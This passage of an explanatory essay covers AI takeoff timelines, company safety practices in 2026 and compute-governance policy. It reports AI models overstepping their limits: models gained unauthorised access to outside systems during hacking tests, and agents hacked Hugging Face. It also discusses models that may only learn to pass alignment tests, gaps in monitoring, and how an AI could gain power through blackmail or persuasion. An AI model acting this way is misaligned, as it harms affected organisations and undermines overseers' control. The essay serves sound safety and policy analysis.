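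The two arguments also concern different periods. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure takeoff from roughly human-level AI, while Shlegeris is mainly interested in the years before it. If a long build-up ended in a sudden jump, there would be a large safety industry when AGI arrived, but its experience would be with weaker systems and it would have only months to adapt. Preparation for those months could still be neglected, even with many people working on safety.

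Cotton-Barratt and Ord also warn against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing an overall strategy, because the strategy may affect how likely a fast takeoff is. They give the example of AI modelled closely on the brain, which would be a bad kind of AI to have in a fast takeoff because it would probably be hard to understand and control. But such an AI might also have more difficulty improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

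### How the arrival date affects the choice

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AI arrives later. First, the fastest feedback loops, such as AI improving its own software, are likely to be automated first. Second, if each improvement is hard to make, AI will take longer to arrive and advance more slowly afterwards.

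Forethought compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, it estimates leverage, meaning how much good a given effort would do if that date proved correct. The probability of each date has to be considered separately.

The value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Forethought thinks that people often forget to ask how the second factor varies between dates. Its two authors estimated it by multiplying the probabilities that humanity avoids extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes, puts people with good enough values in charge, and avoids serious failures of collective judgement:

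| Author | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both estimated that the 2035 scenario would lead to the best future. The 2027 estimates are lower mainly because a fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 estimates are lower mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth about 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would still do more good by focusing on the 2027 scenario if they could reduce the risk by more than about 1.5 points there.

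Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet that condition, because there would be little time to train anyone else before 2027. Funders probably don't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well at short notice. A later and slower takeoff might also let them pay for large numbers of AIs that can do research about as well as people and are still under control. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours dates around 2045, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

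The estimates are very rough. The authors' figures differ by a factor of three to five, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. A difference of 30% to 50% is also small compared with a hundredfold difference in the number of researchers. For someone choosing a technical project, how crowded the field will be probably matters more than how good each future would be.

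### Research that gains or loses value

Many safety researchers study current models as stand-ins for later ones. Their findings are most likely to carry over if dangerous AI arrives soon and resembles today's systems. In a slow takeoff, a finding about a 2026 model may be out of date long before AGI arrives. Companies also have their own reasons to study the products they sell.

Present models may also be misleadingly well behaved. Forethought suggests that they are unusually easy to align because they first learn from human writing, unlike a system trained from scratch to win strategy games. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that he considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, a good alignment result on a present model is weak evidence that its successors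 will be aligned.

Foundational theory, such as a mathematical account of what it means for an AI to have a goal, could take decades, so it would probably come too late for a fast takeoff in the next few years. A slow takeoff leaves more time, and product teams are unlikely to do such work because it doesn't fix any particular product, so Shlegeris's advice would then favour theory. However, AI can already prove major theorems, so later researchers may finish in weeks a proof that would take years today. Early theorists might do more good by working out which definitions and assumptions a useful proof would need.

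A third kind of work is preparing to use AI for alignment research. Using AI this way depends on having a period when it is good enough to help and people can still control it. Suppose it takes three months to choose projects, set aside computing power and build ways to check the results. Doing this in advance would double the useful time if the period lasts six months, but add only about 5% if it lasts five years. Preparation therefore matters most in a fast takeoff, as long as there is such a period. A slow takeoff would still let AI do far more alignment research in total.

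Checking the results may be the hardest part of automated safety research to prepare. For example, the method that Anthropic's AI agents found for supervising a stronger model didn't carry over cleanly to the models the company sells. Tools for automating safety research could also speed up other AI research, which would leave less time to use them for safety work.

### What companies were doing by 2026

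Shlegeris's description of a slow takeoff fits 2026 in one respect, because alignment problems appeared in real systems before AGI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Benton's *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) describes a more severe incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

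The companies responded with a lot of work. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment, including hidden abilities and the monitoring of AI agents inside the company. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. Early in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

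*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of human extinction and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

So industry does a lot of alignment work by default. But these examples don't show how many people do it or whether the work is good enough.

In an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.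 Limited ability is the one protection that is certain to disappear as AI improves, and a fast takeoff would leave little time to replace it.

METR's October test of OpenAI's internal monitoring also found gaps. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

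Anthropic's evidence on automated AI research had similar problems. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from such automation was very low, but found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support that conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still judged the risk from the July models to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

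METR had far more access to Anthropic's private data for the November review. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Other researchers therefore can't fully check METR's reasoning.

The worry that companies would fix only visible problems also has some support. Cotra writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a model behaves well in general or has only learned to pass the tests. *the perilous state of frontier ai* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that leading companies consistently report scores on tests of ability but not on most safety tests.

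People may disagree about the cause of a failure even when the failure is visible. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a configuration error rather than evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

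Benton thinks competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do it too much harm. Amodei's reply to the same critic, which Mowshowitz also reprints, lists safety measures that cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological weapons. Companies clearly accept some costs for safety, but those filters address misuse by people, which is easier to recognise than a model that hides its intentions.

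If industry continues in this way, extra researchers could do the most good where product teams and customers have the least reason to look. They could develop tests that a model can't easily learn to pass, or ways for outsiders to check a company's evidence without exposing its secrets. Outside checks can help even before reviewers reach any conclusions. For example, Anthropic's first search missed one of its four hacking incidents, and the company found the relevant transcripts only while gathering material for METR.

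## What the answers change for policy

Outside researchers can test models and question a company's evidence, but only a government can make the company slow down. Matthew Barnett suggested that a government could do this by controlling access to chips if hardware drives progress, or by influencing researchers if software does.

Chips are much easier to control than software. Only a few factories can make the best ones, and inspectors can count them, whereas a researcher can carry an idea across a border without anyone noticing. Governments have therefore mostly acted on hardware, even though software contributes a large share of AI progress.

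### How long a shortage of chips holds back a rival

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and other rivals since 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration also capped exports of computing power to most other countries, but its successor withdrew the rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI could import advanced chips.

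Faster software progress shortens the lead that an advantage in chips provides. Suppose export controls leave a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute but equally good software. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the rival can match the leader's current model in about 2.1 years. If it cuts the compute tenfold a year, the rival needs one year.

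Recent experience fits the faster rate better. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Yet Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that US companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). This evidence is rough, because other Chinese developers have more money than those two, and all Chinese developers can learn from the leading models' answers.

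Whether a delay of a year or two is useful depends on the danger. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, distinguish abilities that have a ceiling from those that don't. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra compute no longer matters to someone who only wants to beat a human. Similarly, an AI is dangerous once it can reliably guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and chip controls can only postpone the day when a poorer developer has such a model. In cyberwarfare, however, there is no obvious ceiling on how many targets an AI can attack at once or how fast it can adapt to defenders, so a country with more compute could keep its lead indefinitely. Export controls are therefore more useful in a contest between states than for keeping one particular ability out of everyone's reach.

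### Why a fixed threshold wears away

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra supervision. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed additional duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). A US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2024), but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

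As software improves, dangerous capabilities become possible below the threshold. The table shows how long it takes before a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs only 10^25:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis for the rate | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3.1 years |
| 3-fold | Several estimates for language models | 2.1 years |
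| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1 year |
| 16-fold | MIRI's median estimate for catching up with earlier models | 10 months |

A fixed threshold will also cover more models as companies keep training larger ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Lowering the threshold to catch capable small models will give regulators even more models to supervise, while raising it to keep the number manageable will miss more of the capable small ones.

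If efficiency gains depend on scale, the threshold would become outdated more slowly. Suppose a new method gives no benefit at 10^24 FLOP, a tenfold efficiency gain at 10^26 and a hundredfold gain at 10^28. A company at the frontier could truthfully report that its software had become 100 times more efficient. But a capability that used to need 10^26 FLOP would now need 10^25, rather than the 10^24 that a hundredfold gain would imply, and a developer limited to 10^24 would have gained nothing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large companies much more than small ones. If their 20-fold gain for the smallest models applied generally, a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a given capability would take about eight and a half years.

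This protection applies mainly to developers who train a model from scratch. The original method may work only at 10^28 FLOP, but copying the result through distillation can take far less compute. Distillation can therefore spread a capability long before anyone could have developed it independently with little compute.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that some kinds of training raise ability much more than others for the same amount of compute, and that a model's abilities also depend on the tools it can use, such as web search. A compute threshold is therefore a poor way to decide which models are safe, but it is still an easy way to decide which to examine first, because a regulator can apply it before training begins.

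### What slower growth in computing would delay

A government could also try to slow the growth of computing power everywhere. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon for software tasks. They assumed that software efficiency, A, improves according to this equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

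If experiment compute (E) grows at a steady rate, software efficiency (A) eventually grows λ/β times as fast, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Halving the growth rate of all research compute therefore halves the growth rate of software efficiency too. The time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, would then double about every fourteen months.

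The team applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds at them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the work remains when it begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen after five doublings. A milestone ten doublings away then arrives almost three years late, and one fifteen doublings away almost six years late. A government that wants to delay the most powerful AI can therefore gain a lot of time by slowing compute growth early.

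Growth in AI compute may slow somewhat without any new law. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a large data centre takes one to two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five.

The forecast assumes that the compute view is right. Its equation contains no research labour, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion, as Whitfill and colleagues point out. They tested a different part of their model, the link between compute and ability. In two families of models that came in several sizes but had nearly the same training methods, the time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute, though it levelled off a little at the top. This supports the link, but not the assumption that research depends only on experiments. If millions of AI researchers can make up for missing chips, the delays will be shorter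 than forecast.

The AI Futures Model includes AI labour, and compute limits still have a large effect. Cutting a company's research compute to a tenth makes takeoff about six times longer in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. But the model also treats experiments as the main bottleneck once AI does most of the research, so it doesn't independently confirm the compute view.

### Restricting the research itself

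A limit on compute still lets researchers look for methods that need less of it. Peter Barnett catalogued past innovations and concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such discoveries dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Both could be right, because Barnett's conclusion is mainly about making discoveries, while Gundlach and colleagues also consider the benefit from using them. For example, a strict cap in 2017 would not have prevented the invention of the Transformer, but it would have removed most of its benefit.

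A government that wants to stop AI progress for many years can't rely on a cap on computing alone, because better software keeps undermining it. MIRI's draft international agreement of November 2025 would therefore restrict research as well as computing. A coalition led by the US and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify.

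The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce. Many of the innovations in Peter Barnett's catalogue needed so few chips that a small group could have developed them in secret. A ban would also prohibit a lot of harmless work, since a method that makes a translation program cheaper to train may do the same for a dangerous model.

AI that does research changes this problem, because it runs on chips in a company's data centres, where auditors can inspect its activity. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, includes two proposals that exploit this:

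- Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for improving their models. They would publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. That would discourage them from disguising other research as safety work, since competitors would get the results free.
- Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

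The compute rule would be more restrictive if progress depends mainly on experiments. If it depends mainly on insight, people and AI could still make a lot of progress with the remaining 5%. An advantage of the nine-month rule is that it slows AI progress most when AI is speeding up research. Someone who doubts that AI will help much with research should expect the rule to be a small burden, so people on both sides of the takeoff debate could accept it. However, it would not stop human researchers, and auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

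### Whether it is safer to start early

Governments also have to decide when to slow AI down, and some people have argued that doing so too early makes a fast takeoff more likely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was early AGI and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the best case its two authors could find for this view, though neither was fully convinced.

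One argument against banning large training runs starts from the claim that a slow takeoff is safer, because governments have time to respond and developers can use each generation of AI to help align the next. On this reasoning, takeoff is more likely to be slow if AGI comes early, while a few fairly cautious Western companies lead the field and there are few spare chips. A large stock of unused computing power, called a compute overhang, could let developers make a sudden jump. A month during takeoff is also more useful than a month beforehand, because researchers can study powerful systems directly. A ban could therefore backfire by letting chips pile up until someone lifts it.

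AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that this happens only if the ban ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can then largely return to where it would have been. A limit that rises gradually avoids much of the problem. The argument also depends on the assumption that computing power limits takeoff. If AI can improve its own software quickly with a modest number of chips, reaching AGI early gives much less protection.

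Commenters on the article objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. A company can bring AGI closer, but it has much less control over what happens next. One commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so hurrying toward AGI lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, so hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, humanity's chance is 25% if it hurries and 3% if it waits. The commenter invented these numbers, and the result depends almost entirely on the 50%. If hurrying raised the chance in the second world only to 6%, both policies would average 3%.

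Another commenter guessed that a pause gains about six months now for every three lost later. On that guess, a pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month now. A third commenter put it at ten times as much, which would make the pause a net loss.

Events since then have weakened the case for hurrying. Chinese companies are now close behind the leaders, so an agreement among a few Western companies would no longer be enough. If takeoff is about to start, or already has, the valuable months are the present ones, and the same reasoning favours slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for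 slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

Uncertainty about when takeoff will start is a good reason to prefer adjustable measures. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof suggests caps that rise at a variable rate or taxes that governments can raise and lower. A complete pause that comes too early may use up political support without adding time when it matters most.

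### What a six-week delay buys

Anthropic's training delay shows how much the value of a pause depends on what it stops. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. He said the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, and that no incident had prompted it.

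The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true delay is slightly longer. But Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime, so it can start training in January with better methods than it had in November and make up most of the lost time. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this build-up of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang.

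If the final training run were the main bottleneck, a six-week delay would set the company back by close to six weeks. The setback would likely be small if the bottleneck were experiments, because the company could use the idle chips to run more of them. The same would be true if the bottleneck were insight, because researchers and their AI assistants could keep working on new ideas, or data, because the company could spend the six weeks making new practice tasks.

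A pause therefore has to restrict whatever is producing the improvements. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project's median estimates are much larger for these waits than for the training delay:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
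|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The later milestone is delayed more because each delayed model also starts helping to build its successor later. Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These estimates are very uncertain, and the longer wait would cause this much delay only if companies applied it to every small improvement. The estimates also depend on AI doing a lot of the research. If AI contributes less than the model assumes, both the waiting periods and the acceleration they are meant to slow will matter less.

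The training delay may still have been worthwhile. Better security could stop a rival from stealing the model, and such a theft would wipe out a lead of many months. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. If insight limits the pace of progress, moving those researchers could slow the company more than the training delay did.

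None of these measures provides the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which is much longer than the US lead over China. He therefore wants the US to pause AI research while it seeks an international deal, and mentions MIRI's draft as one possible model. The AI Futures Project's plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040.

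### If AI can think but robots lag

Some dangers from AI would arrive even if learning from video and simulation never produced a dependable robot. Amodei's September essay lists loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. A cyberattack requires only computers, and although a person would have to do the physical work of making a biological weapon, AI could tell them how. Defences against hacking and checks on who can order dangerous biological materials would therefore be urgent long before household robots were common.

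A complete AI takeover would be harder without capable robots, because AI would still need people to run power stations and replace broken chips. Killing everyone would also destroy the AI. In her Planned Obsolescence article, Cotra ties the risk of extinction to how quickly AI can develop physical technology, including technology that would let it survive without people. Even without robots, AI could gain power by paying, persuading or blackmailing people, and a small group could use an obedient AI to do the same. Until capable robots exist, governments should watch especially closely who controls the most capable models and whether AI is gaining influence over companies and armies. They should also track robot production, because AI would depend less on people as robots improved.

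Slow progress in robotics would also reduce the advantage of being first. Cotra argues that a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it produced a lead of centuries in weapons technology. If people still have to build and test each weapon by hand, rivals have more time to respond, and their governments have less reason to race. Cyberweapons are the main exception.

Chip controls would also last longer if robotics advances slowly. A superhuman AI might design a better chip factory in days, but construction workers would still have to build it. With capable robots, a country cut off from foreign chips could develop its own supply much sooner. However, slow progress in robotics wouldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion.

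Economic growth could lag far behind AI's abilities, so a government that waited for a boom before acting could be years late. It would do better to base its rules on tests of what AI can do. Office workers would also lose jobs before plumbers and builders did, so a scheme that retrained manual workers for desk jobs would move them into work that would disappear sooner.
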